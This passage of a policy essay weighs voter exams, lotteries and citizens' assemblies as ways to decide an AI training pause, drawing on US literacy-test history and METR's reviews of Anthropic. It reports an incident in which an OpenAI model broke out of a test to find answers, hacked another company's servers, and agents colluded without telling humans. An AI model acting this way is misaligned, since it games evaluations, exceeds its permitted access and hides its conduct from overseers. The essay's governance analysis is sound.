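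| 7 | An expert who thinks the danger is large makes the case for it. |
| 8 | An expert who thinks it is small does the same. |
| 9 | The two question each other. |
| 10 | Small groups list what the two agree on and where they part. |
| 11 | Patients, workers and companies describe what a pause would cost them. |
| 12 | Specialists explain whether other countries would follow and how inspectors could check. |
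| **Break** | **Fifty experts score the claims that the pre-voters found most important.** |
| **Day 3** | **The evidence** |
| 13 | Pre-voters see the scores, including the full spread of answers. |
| 14–15 | They question panel members from both ends of the range. |
| 16 | In pairs, each person explains the case they find less convincing, and an expert who holds that view corrects the explanation. |
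| 17 | Groups rank the three options on a low, a middle and a high estimate of the risk. |
| 18 | They send their remaining questions to the experts. |
| **Day 4** | **The decision** |
| 19 | Experts answer, and correct anything that has changed since Day 1. |
| 20 | Pre-voters take a quiz and go over their mistakes. |
| 21–22 | Small groups discuss values, such as how to weigh delayed medicines against future generations. |
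| 23 | Pre-voters think alone, with no discussion. |
| 24 | They vote in secret. |

The timetable covers few facts and returns to each, because the 2023 forum suggests that people retain little from a briefing they go through once. It also gives most of the second weekend to the dispute over how large the risk is, which scoring panels can't resolve for the pre-voters.

Questioning the experts takes several hours. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning about evidence to a muscle, which grows with practice and weakens without it. Chwalisz and her colleagues warn against AI tools that give participants finished conclusions. They prefer tools that turn a dense briefing into a podcast or sort participants' questions so that the experts can answer the most important ones. Their concern also applies to López-Guerra's panels, since a score from fifty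 professors is a finished conclusion. Pre-voters who only read the scores will not be able to weigh the evidence themselves when the scores are split.

The programme would be expensive but affordable for a country. Paying 10,000 pre-voters $200 a day for four days would cost $8 million. Dividing them into groups of twelve would require more than 830 trained facilitators, and finding those facilitators would probably be harder than finding the money. The few experts on each side could speak to everyone by video, but a pre-voter would then have little chance to question one in person.

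Nobody knows whether 24 hours of training would be enough. Before relying on it, a government could find out fairly cheaply by recruiting 600 people, training a random half and giving all of them the same test a month later. The test should include common misconceptions and some unfamiliar problems, such as judging what a new safety test shows, because people can repeat a definition without being able to use it.

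### Should the training end in an exam?

The obvious remedy for pre-voters who learn little is to combine the two designs by drawing people at random, training them, and giving a vote only to those who then pass an exam. This exam would be fairer than Brennan's in one way, because every candidate would have had the same teaching and the same paid time to study. It would also give people a reason to concentrate during the training.

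The exam would improve the decision more in a small group than in a large one. Suppose about 70% of pre-voters learn the material and are each right about the vote 60% of the time. The rest keep a shared misconception and are right only 40% of the time. If 1,000 pre-voters vote independently, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time even with everyone voting, so an exam can add almost nothing. With only 101 pre-voters, the majority is right about 80% of the time, and removing the 30 who failed to learn the material raises that to about 96%. A lottery with thousands of voters could therefore tolerate many who had learned little. In practice the gain from an exam would be smaller, since all the voters would have had the same briefing and would share its mistakes.

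However, the people who passed an exam would be less representative of the public than those drawn, because people with more schooling would probably pass more often. Their opinions might also differ from the public's. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict control of advanced AI, adults who knew more about AI's abilities were more likely to support strong regulation. The views of frequent AI users, self-described experts and people in the technology industry were closer to those of adults who knew less.

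Small differences of this kind could decide a close vote. If 480 of 1,000 trained pre-voters favour a pause and 80% of them pass, while 70% of the other 520 pass, support for the pause rises from 48% of those trained to 51% of those who can vote. Supporters of the pause might have passed more often because they understood the dangers better, or because the questions happened to suit them. The same doubt applies to an exam without training, but it should be weaker after training because everyone has heard both sides.

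An exam at the end could also be more humiliating than one at the start. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg distinguishes being competent now from having the capacity to become competent. López-Guerra uses this distinction to defend the lottery, on the grounds that it treats everyone as ignorant of the question but nobody as incapable of learning. People who fail Brennan's exam can say that they never studied, but failing after four days of teaching is in effect an official finding that they couldn't learn. People who expected this might refuse to take part, which would skew the group before the training began.

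Testing people before the training would be even worse, because it would exclude the people the training is for. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* lists the exclusion of people without AI knowledge as one fault of the public consultations AI companies have run.

It might be better to use the exam to test the training. Everyone who completed the training would vote, whatever their score, but the vote would go ahead only once, say, 80% of the group could answer each of a few essential questions. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Democratic AI is Possible* that giving binding power to a process that leaves its participants uninformed can commit everyone to a badly made decision. A group standard would guard against that without excluding anybody. The 2023 forum would have fallen short of this standard on every question in every country.

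If missing the standard cancelled the vote, about a fifth of the pre-voters could block a decision they disliked by deliberately giving wrong answers. A group that fell short should get another day of training and then vote. The scores should be published with the result so that other citizens could see how much the voters had understood.

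## Who would write the questions and the briefings

The people who run a four-day training programme make many choices. They pick one expert to argue that the danger from AI is large and another to argue that it is small, and they decide which beliefs count as misconceptions in the quiz. Exam writers make similar choices. Any of these people who care about the result of a vote on pausing AI training can do a lot to change it.

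Ilya Somin thinks the risk of manipulation is a serious flaw in both exams and lotteries. López-Guerra reports that Somin argues whoever designs the lottery's discussions could easily slant them and would have good reason to. Somin thinks exams are no safer, because sitting legislators would have to approve them. Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, quotes Somin's list of what a government could manipulate in an exam: the choice of questions, the weight of each one, and the score that counts as fully informed.

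An exam author could cheat using only accurate, relevant questions. Suppose 450 of 1,000 people favour a pause and 550 oppose it. Supporters answer 75% of questions about AI safety correctly and 65% of questions about machine learning, and these percentages are reversed for opponents. The exam has 20 questions and a pass mark of 14.

| Questions on the exam | Supporters who pass | Opponents who pass | Support for a pause among those who pass |
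|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on AI safety | 354 | 229 | 61% |
| 10 on each | 274 | 335 | 45% |
| 20 on machine learning | 187 | 432 | 30% |

Whoever writes the exam could determine which side wins by choosing which questions to ask, even if both sides accept the answer to every question. Whoever prepares a briefing can do much the same by giving one side a better speaker or an extra hour.

### Whether the designs are equally exposed

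López-Guerra accepts Somin's point about the lottery, and grants that universal suffrage has an advantage in places where good institutions can't keep the risk low. But he sees no reason to think exams would be harder to manipulate, since a test is as easy to slant as a briefing. He also thinks there are many ways to protect both designs from incumbents, though never perfectly, and that in some countries capture would not be a serious concern. His article doesn't describe these protections.

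He is probably right that exams and training are about equally exposed to bias, but people would find it in different ways. Anyone can read an exam after the vote, and a statistician can compare how supporters and opponents did on each question. Training is harder to check because much of it happens in hundreds of small groups, where a facilitator can favour one side just by deciding who speaks next. However, pre-voters can ask a speaker awkward questions, while exam candidates have no similar way to challenge the answer key.

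Gibbons thinks critics make capture sound too easy. He finds that even a party that wrote the exam alone and wanted only to keep power would face two obstacles.

Courts might strike down a slanted exam. American judges have sometimes struck down gerrymandered districts, whose boundaries politicians drew to gain an advantage, when the politicians had relied on race. But Gibbons notes that the Supreme Court has put purely partisan gerrymandering outside the reach of federal courts. An exam that favoured one side of the argument about AI would be more like partisan gerrymandering, so an American court might refuse to hear the case.

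The other obstacle is that opponents can work out which questions favour the party in power and coach their own supporters, or even pay them to study. Gibbons concedes that it takes less effort to pick questions your supporters can already answer than to teach the answers to people who don't know them. The party in power can coach its side too. Gibbons also cites the political theorist Samuel Bagg, who warns that the cost of coaching could make parties more dependent on rich donors. In a vote on AI, companies could probably pay for much more coaching than the groups that want a pause. Coaching would be of little use against a slanted lottery, since outsiders might not know who the pre-voters were.

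Gibbons argues more broadly that if the danger of capture rules out voter exams, it also rules out many other government powers. A government that can punish misinformation could choose to punish only its opponents' falsehoods. It could also admit the immigrants most likely to vote for it, or set taxes that drive its opponents' supporters out of the area. Most people accept state control of immigration and taxes anyway. Gibbons still thinks capture is a serious problem for voter exams, and that it may count against some of these other powers too.

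The comparison is incomplete because voters can remove a government that abuses its power to tax, but they may not be able to if it has also chosen who votes. Bagg defends universal suffrage and competitive elections partly because they make it harder for an elite to entrench itself. A special electorate for decisions about AI would be less dangerous in this respect than an exam for general elections, since everybody could still vote out the politicians who had approved a slanted exam. But that would not help if the slanted vote had already led to a catastrophe.

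### Literacy tests in the United States

The philosopher Justin Klocksiem, whom Gibbons also quotes, is highly certain that a government would use voter exams to keep ethnic minorities from voting. American officials did this for decades. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids denying anyone the vote because of race, but racists in the South used literacy tests to get around it, according to an essay excerpted by The Living Library.

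Under Mississippi's 1890 constitution, people registering to vote had to read a section of the state constitution, understand it when an official read it aloud, or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it. In the 1950s the state also began requiring applicants to show that they understood the duties of citizenship. The county registrar chose the section and judged the answers without an answer key.

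The US Supreme Court collected examples of the results in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966). One Mississippi registrar made Black applicants interpret a provision about the interest rate on the Chickasaw School Fund. Another rejected six Black applicants with university degrees, three of whom also had master's degrees. In Louisiana, a white applicant satisfied the registrar by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". By 1964 only about 6% of Black adults in Mississippi were registered.

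New York tried to run a fairer test. From the early 1920s, new voters had to take it unless they could prove they had an eighth-grade education. In 1923 the state put its Board of Regents, which oversees education, in charge of the test, so local officials no longer decided what to ask. Test-takers read a short passage and answered questions about it, which required no outside knowledge. About 15% failed, according to The Living Library.

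The Regents test was still in English. Puerto Ricans in New York were American citizens, but some who could read a Spanish newspaper couldn't pass. Some of the law's supporters had intended this sort of result, because they wanted to keep immigrants from voting.

Congress ended the tests in stages. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended them in places that had used a test and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. It also protected people who had finished sixth grade in Puerto Rico's Spanish-language schools. By 1967 about 60% of Black adults in Mississippi had registered. Congress extended the suspension to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975.

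No American state may require voters to show that they can read or that they have "knowledge of any particular subject", and this ban applies to votes on ballot propositions as well as candidates. Congress would have to change the law before an exam could decide who votes in a referendum on AI. A council that people joined by passing an exam might fall outside the ban.

A standardised exam with anonymous marking would remove the worst fault of the Southern tests, since nobody could give one applicant an easy question and another an impossible one, or pass a friend who wrote nonsense. But somebody would still choose the content, the language and the pass mark. Unequal schooling would matter too. In 1969 the Supreme Court refused to let a North Carolina county bring back its literacy test, even if officials ran it impartially, because the county had given Black children inferior schools. An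 exam on AI would raise a similar problem if graduates did better on it than other people, as they did on the German test AICOS.

Exemptions can also make a fair test unfair. In 1962 Louisiana introduced a multiple-choice citizenship test that left registrars much less discretion. White voters had already registered under looser rules and didn't have to take it. A federal court stopped the state from using the test in 21 parishes until everybody there had registered again, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. The same objection would apply to an AI exam that let company boards and safety councils keep their power without passing it.

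### What Brennan says about abuse

The Nation's *Blaming the People* complains that Brennan knows this history and wants readers to ignore it. But Brennan does take abuse seriously in his 2011 article, where he writes that the exams would be written and run by real people, who often respond badly to bad incentives. The party in power might use an exam to exclude its opponents, and interest groups might fight for control of the agency in charge. He accepts that a very badly run system could produce worse results than universal suffrage.

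He takes some comfort in the anger citizens feel when someone tries to take away people's votes, because it might lead them to watch an exam agency more closely than most of the government. He also thinks epistocracy would work better in societies with high trust and little corruption. He acknowledges that this is a difficulty, since he would trust Denmark more than Italy to produce a good exam but thinks Italy has the greater need for one.

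Brennan suggests starting small, perhaps in a single American state, and choosing a fairly honest one, such as New Hampshire rather than Rhode Island. He told the journalist Sean Illing that restricting the vote to people who pass a test is probably the worst form of epistocracy.

A local trial would work poorly for AI. New Hampshire can't pause training in California, and a trial that went well on a harmless question would show little about how hard people would try to cheat when billions of dollars depended on the result. A government could at least test whether the choice of author matters. It could have two teams, working separately from the same instructions, each write an exam, and then give both exams to the same 2,000 people. If the two exams passed noticeably different people, or people with different views on a pause, choosing the team would be a political decision.

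### Five possible authors

The people who know most about AI tend to have the most to gain from the result:

| Author | What they know | What they stand to gain | How they could bias the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The law, security threats, some secret test results | A result that suits the current government | Dwell on foreign rivals; rewrite the material after an election |
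| AI companies | How their own models behave, and what is coming next | Revenue if training continues; an advantage if limits hurt rivals more | Hold back unfavourable evidence |
| Academic panel | Published research | Grants, reputation, jobs in industry | Present their field's assumptions as settled |
| Opposed camps | The best arguments on each side | A win for their own side | Remove questions that help the other side; avoid subjects that neither likes |
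| Citizens drawn by lot | What ordinary people find confusing or one-sided | Very little as a group | Repeat what their own advisers told them |

An advantage of using an agency is that people can hold it to account through elections and the courts. But elections also change the agency's instructions, as they did with the US citizenship exam. A government that had promised to beat China at AI might brief pre-voters thoroughly on Chinese progress and only briefly on loss of control, without saying anything false.

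AI companies could write the most up-to-date material, but they also have the strongest reason to slant it. They already help with public forums on AI, including one that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft and others in 2025. That is reasonable when the subject is how people want to use AI agents. But a company that helped to write the exam for a vote on its own training runs would have a conflict of interest, because it would be influencing the people who judge its case.

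### Evidence that companies keep private

AI companies would influence the questions and briefings even if they were kept out of the drafting, because they hold much of the evidence. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from AI companies.

Outside evaluators can fill only part of this gap. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, began studying Anthropic's internal data in mid-August 2026. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. METR also interviewed staff, and it published the results in November.

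METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the missing material was difficult even to describe without revealing it.

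Anthropic's reason for withholding the information was that it could speed up other AI developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic adds that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The argument about other developers complicates the case for full disclosure before a vote. If voters are deciding whether AI is advancing too fast, a briefing that helped every laboratory go faster would make the problem worse. But a company can use the same argument to withhold evidence that would embarrass it, and outsiders can't tell whether it has done so.

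The gap matters less if López-Guerra is right that voters need only the experts' conclusions. They could learn in one sentence that METR thinks the pace of progress has doubled. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. When experts are unsure, voters need some of the reasons, and in this case they can't see them.

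A dispute over the same company's August risk report shows how this could affect an answer key. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. An examiner who had seen only the public version might have set a true-or-false question on whether AI had at least doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, with "false" as the answer. The private version would have shown the examiner that the answer was too uncertain for such a question.

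Company reports can mislead examiners in other ways. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about the overall risk. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. A briefing that copied the February report would have given pre-voters a bad argument for a reasonable conclusion.

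One solution is to show the confidential evidence to the people who write the material but not to the voters. If each person with access had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 2% for a panel of 20, while a group of 10,000 pre-voters would almost certainly produce one. A legislature could require companies to open their records to the panel and let the panel, rather than the company, decide what to leave out of the briefing. The panel's independence would then matter more, because voters would have to trust it.

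Anthropic's own rule for evaluators, that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, is a reasonable start for choosing authors. The evaluator METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. An author who will need a company's cooperation later may hesitate to annoy it, even if the company pays them nothing.

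Even with full disclosure, some questions would remain open. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. An author who included such a score in a briefing would have to explain this doubt, and would have some freedom in how strongly to state it.

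### Assumptions that researchers would bring

Academics, particularly those who study human extinction, seem a natural choice to write the questions and briefings for a vote about catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of human extinction rests on a set of beliefs that few people share, which they call the techno-utopian approach. Its supporters think that technologically enhanced successors to humans could live far better lives than ours, that the best future contains as much total well-being as possible, and that people today therefore have an overwhelming duty to protect the very long-term future.

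These beliefs affect what the field counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of an existential risk is one that threatens either extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. Cremer and Kemp point out that under this approach, a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. A syllabus that used the definition would classify both a permanent halt to AI and an AI that killed everyone as existential catastrophes, which would seem absurd to someone who mainly wants people to survive.

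Their evidence that these beliefs are rare is uneven. In one of the few surveys of philosophers, fewer than a quarter accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes this view of well-being. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men, but this is weak evidence of who studies AI risk now. Their observation that the field clusters around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco and gets money from very rich donors is more relevant, as are the ties that many experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had to effective altruism.

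A concern can be common even if some people hold it for unusual reasons. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to agree that extinction would be bad, and they say that an unpopular view may still be correct. A parent can fear that AI could kill her children without holding any theory about future populations. Their criticism is strongest where a syllabus goes beyond the danger to people alive now.

Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's factual assumptions. Researchers often treat AI as a greater threat than climate change although they have much less data about it, partly because a complete story in which AI kills everyone is easier to imagine. Cremer and Kemp think such stories reflect the preferences and imagination of the people who tell them. The field also assumes that nobody can stop technological progress. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest source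 of existential risk this century, but he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than a halt or democratic control. A British policy report repeated his advice.

Authors who shared that assumption might have left a pause off the ballot, so researchers who worry about AI would not necessarily slant the material towards a pause. But Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now want to slow AI development soon. The same profession could therefore have written syllabuses with opposite recommendations in 2024 and 2026.

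Cremer and Kemp object to basing decisions on expected loss when the probabilities are very uncertain. An exam can fairly test whether people can calculate expected loss, but a briefing that taught it as the correct way to decide would favor one side of that dispute.

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of the long-term future. Briefing writers could follow this by defining a catastrophe by the number of deaths, covering its causes in one session, and leaving the value of future generations to another. They should also state their assumptions, since readers can discount a view more easily when they know who holds it. Critics of the field would bring their own assumptions, such as that present harms deserve more attention, so replacing one group of academics with the other wouldn't solve the problem.

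### Opposed camps and ordinary citizens

A panel with both supporters and opponents of a pause would make each camp's assumptions easier to spot, because the other camp would be looking for them. Lawyers in American jury trials can strike a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, and a panel could do the same with exam questions. Each camp would write 30 questions, and each could then strike 20. If each struck the 20 opposing questions that hurt it most, the exam would have 20 questions, ten from each camp.

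Letting each side strike questions protects both sides only if both also write questions. Suppose an agency wrote all 60 questions, and 45 favoured opponents of a pause while 15 favoured supporters. If supporters struck 20 of the 45 and opponents struck all 15, the remaining 25 would all favour opponents.

The two camps might still produce a poor exam. Opponents of a pause could strike every question on instrumental convergence, and supporters could strike every question on how a delay would harm patients, leaving only uncontroversial questions about how language models learn. To prevent this, the panel could first agree on a list of subjects and require at least one question on each. Strikes should also be limited, because otherwise a camp that expected to lose could block the vote by rejecting every question.

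Strikes are less useful for briefings, where the worst bias is often an omission, because striking a sentence can't add missing information. Each side therefore needs its own pages and hours in the briefings, which the other side may answer but not edit.

Whoever chooses the camps also decides which disagreements the voters hear about, because both camps may want to avoid the same subject. For example, AI companies and the researchers who fear catastrophe mostly agree that AI will soon be extremely powerful. A panel made up of those two groups would have no seat for someone who expects progress to stall, or for a translator who has already lost work to AI.

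Citizens drawn by lot could make that choice with less at stake. Brennan has suggested a similar method for defining political competence, based on the elections of the Venetian republic. A lottery would pick 500 citizens, and a second would pick 100 of them. Those 100 would nominate others from the 500, each needing 66 votes, and another draw would reduce the nominees to 25 electors. The electors would nominate candidates for a council, each needing 18 votes, and a final draw would leave 21 members. The council would write the legal definition of competence on which the exam was based.

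The draws make bribery difficult because nobody knows in advance whom to bribe. The voting removes people most of the others distrust. A faction with 40 of the 100 places couldn't nominate anybody alone, but it could block anyone it disliked, so nominees would have to be acceptable to both sides. If the two sides couldn't agree on anybody, the procedure would fail.

Brennan's 21 council members would probably know little about AI, so whoever briefed them could indirectly steer the exam. The members might also leave out catastrophe, as the Swiss assembly's proposals did. Citizens are therefore better suited to judging material than to writing it. They could choose the camps, hear both sides when one camp accuses another of writing a misleading question, and read the draft briefing before anyone uses it.

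The writers could ask fifty people who have not yet taken a side to read a draft briefing and guess which side the writers were on. If nearly all of them gave the same answer, the writers would have to revise the draft.

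## Which AI decisions such voters could take

A fair briefing takes weeks to write and days to teach, and some decisions about AI can't wait that long. Others depend on evidence that a company won't publish, or on details that only a few engineers understand. So a government that wanted to use an exam or a lottery would first have to find a decision that the voters could make.

### Four tasks

In an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Xiyue divides AI governance into four tasks: stating values and acceptable risk, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing whether institutions acted properly. Xiyue would give citizens' assemblies the first and last tasks and let them set limits on emergency action in advance, but would not have them diagnose incidents.

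*There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) describes an incident that raises all four. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, writes that an OpenAI model broke out of a test to look for the answers and hacked into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of AI agents colluded, and none tried to tell a human.

| Task | Question after the incident | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
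| Values and acceptable risk | How much risk of an escape may a company take when it tests a model? | Citizens drawn by lot |
| Diagnosis | How did the model get out, and why did no agent raise the alarm? | Specialist investigators |
| Emergency response | Should OpenAI shut down similar models tonight? | Officials, within limits that citizens set earlier |
| Review | Did OpenAI take reasonable precautions? | Citizens drawn by lot, using the investigators' findings |

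At present, executives largely decide how much AI risk is acceptable. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as believing that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Austin says the vast majority of people would refuse that trade, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. The poll is weaker evidence than Austin suggests, because someone can want a pause for safeguards and still accept some bad things afterwards.

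Xiyue thinks assemblies suit this task because it calls for judgment about shared purposes and slow discussion does no harm when nobody is waiting for an answer. That seems right, and it favours choosing voters by lottery rather than by exam, since examiners can't fairly mark answers about values and the people who pass may have unusual interests.

Xiyue's example, the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, supports a more modest claim. Its members were given an emissions target and worked out policies to meet it, so they decided how to share a burden, not how much danger to accept. A group that had to set the limit itself might well choose one that nobody could check. Suppose citizens drawn by lot said that a new model may have at most a 1 in a million chance of escaping each time a company tests it. Evaluators would need about 3 million independent tests without an escape to be 95% confident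 that a model met this standard, even if it behaved the same in tests as elsewhere. Citizens could instead set a condition that evaluators can check, for example that after a model escapes, it may not do further research until outsiders have found the cause.

Xiyue gives three reasons against using assemblies for diagnosis: incidents need quick answers, the work is highly specialised, and the details could be dangerous if they spread. The first two also rule out people selected by exam. Someone who passed a test on AI risk could probably explain what 300 clean test runs show, but that is little help in searching logs to find out why hundreds of agents colluded. People who passed could do the smaller job of checking whether the investigators' conclusions follow from their evidence. Ingham and Wiens are willing to trust experts on narrow questions of this sort, such as the choice between two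 bridge designs. The third reason depends more on how many people know the details than on their expertise, since a jury of twelve could keep a secret better than a thousand engineers.

In an emergency, neither design is fast enough. Xiyue proposes that an assembly decide in advance what officials may do, so that they can act quickly within limits the public has accepted. But nobody can list every emergency beforehand, so narrow limits may deny officials a power they need, while broad ones constrain them very little. An expiry date would help. Officials could order a shutdown at once, but the order would lapse after, say, 60 days unless citizens drawn by lot renewed it.

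In a review, citizens would compare what officials and companies did with the standards that applied at the time, much as juries already do when they decide whether a company was negligent. Exam passers would be a worse choice because many would be judging colleagues or former employers. But reviewers would need many of the same confidential records as investigators, so Xiyue's worry about secrecy applies here too. They would also need the power to demand records of incidents that never became public. Tang notes that OpenAI's report on the incident disclosed earlier cheating, and that this case surfaced only because it had harmed an outside company.

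An unclear answer from pre-voters would do more harm than one from an assembly that only advises, because a minister can ask the assembly what it meant, but a court would have to enforce the pre-voters' answer as they gave it.

### A witness for the race

Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI, the most advanced systems at any given time. They note that Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September that the pace should slow, but none of them can safely slow down alone because the companies are racing one another, as are the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules.

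Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the model many people use, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each would rather have a share of the stag, and goes after the hare only if they stop trusting the others to stay. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

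Some invented payoffs show why the difference matters. The numbers are what one laboratory gains:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The laboratory slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **The laboratory races** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival slows down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Slowing down is therefore better if

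$$4q > 2 + q, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Two laboratories can want the same thing, yet one will race because it is only 50% sure that its rival will hold back, while the other will slow down because it is 80% sure. With more rivals, a laboratory must be surer of each one before it slows down. If it has five rivals and any one of them can spoil the slowdown, a 90% chance that each will hold back gives only a 59% chance that all five will.

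Landemore and Tang conclude that the rivals need assurance more than coercion. Someone has to verify what each laboratory is doing, and a witness whom every side trusts has to vouch for it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, which is a start on verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they use, so a competitor has little reason to trust the result, and a rival government has even less. An assembly that reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of companies and governments might be more credible.

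The argument fails if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a government would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. A government might value racing alone that highly if it expected a lead in AI to bring lasting military dominance. Still, fear of slowing down alone, which is worth zero in the table, does seem to explain much of the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

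It is also unclear how an assembly would act as a witness. A thousand people from around the world can't inspect a data centre, so they would have to rely on evaluators, who would need access in China as well as in the United States. Unlike the evaluators, the assembly could provide a standard for judging the findings that was not set by a company or a government.

Tang seems to want firmer rules than assurance alone. Tang writes that companies didn't give up the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer until the Montreal Protocol set a date for ending their use. In a Japanese television interview, summarized in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang says that safe tools such as translation should speed up, and that the computing power meant for systems nobody understands should go to safe uses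 instead. An assembly that took this view would limit certain kinds of work and leave most of the industry alone.

### How the assembly would work

Landemore proposes a three-stage plan in the August essay. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, which could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. Second, people from around the world would discuss the draft together online, with AI facilitators. Third, over several years, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a final global assembly. The United Nations would convene this assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

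The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. States that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, favourable supplies of chips, and diplomatic credibility. But other states could hardly punish the United States by withholding chips, because it is home to leading AI companies and chip designers. The Declaration also took decades to gain its influence, and Landemore fears there may not be enough time even for a global assembly.

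Landemore admits that the first stage has problems. The people who answered might not represent humanity, and the companies would control the models that summarised their answers. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. A company that wanted no limits on its research would also be poorly placed to ask the public about such limits.

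The August essay leaves open how many members the global assembly would have and how they would learn about AI. An earlier proposal, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), gave some of the missing detail. It suggested that the United Nations commission an assembly, that separate groups design and run it, and that former members help govern it. In a discussion on the website of moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, Tang recommended linking regional assemblies to a global one while people set the agenda online.

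Taiwan has shown that a group chosen by lottery can work quickly. After scammers used fake videos of Nvidia's chief executive in advertisements, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers. *Cyber Ambassador*, a website about Tang's work, reports that thousands of people volunteered and that a lottery chose 447 who mirrored the population. They met in 44 online rooms, an AI system combined their proposals the same day, and 85% agreed with the result. Parliament then passed a law with support from several parties. The subject was easier than catastrophic risk, because almost everyone dislikes scams and people can recognise them without secret evidence.

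Members of Landemore's assembly would have a much larger constituency than López-Guerra's pre-voters, but less power. They would write principles for the whole world instead of making a binding choice for one country, and everyone else could take part at an earlier stage. A global assembly therefore has to persuade the public, while a lottery needs a state that will enforce the result.

### May a stronger model build the next one?

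In the same Japanese interview, Tang says that some people most fear AI training a successor that is more capable but no more transparent. To address this, Amodei has proposed that a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones should have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could increase it substantially (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

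Suppose a legislature took the decision about extending the wait away from the agency. It could give it to 10,000 pre-voters or to a council of 50, drawn from people who had passed an exam. (Brennan's council would admit everybody who passed, which would be far too many for secret evidence.) With a 60-day wait, the timetable might be:

| Day | Enfranchisement lottery | Exam council |
|---|---|---|
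| Beforehand | The state draws 10,000 people to serve for a year | The state holds an annual exam and draws 50 of those who pass |
| 0 | The company finishes training, and the wait begins | The same |
| 1–28 | Evaluators test the model | Evaluators test the model and brief the council weekly |
| 29–35 | A panel writes a briefing, and both camps answer it | The council reads the evaluators' full report |
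| 36–51 | Pre-voters train over two weekends, then vote | The council questions the evaluators and votes by day 42 |
| 52–60 | Officials check the count, and courts hear objections | Courts hear objections, with time to spare |

The state has to select both groups beforehand, because 60 days would not be enough to invite people, excuse some and replace them, or to write, hold and mark a new exam. Even so, the lottery has almost no room for delay. If the wait were 90 days, evaluators could have another month, which would probably help more than extra training.

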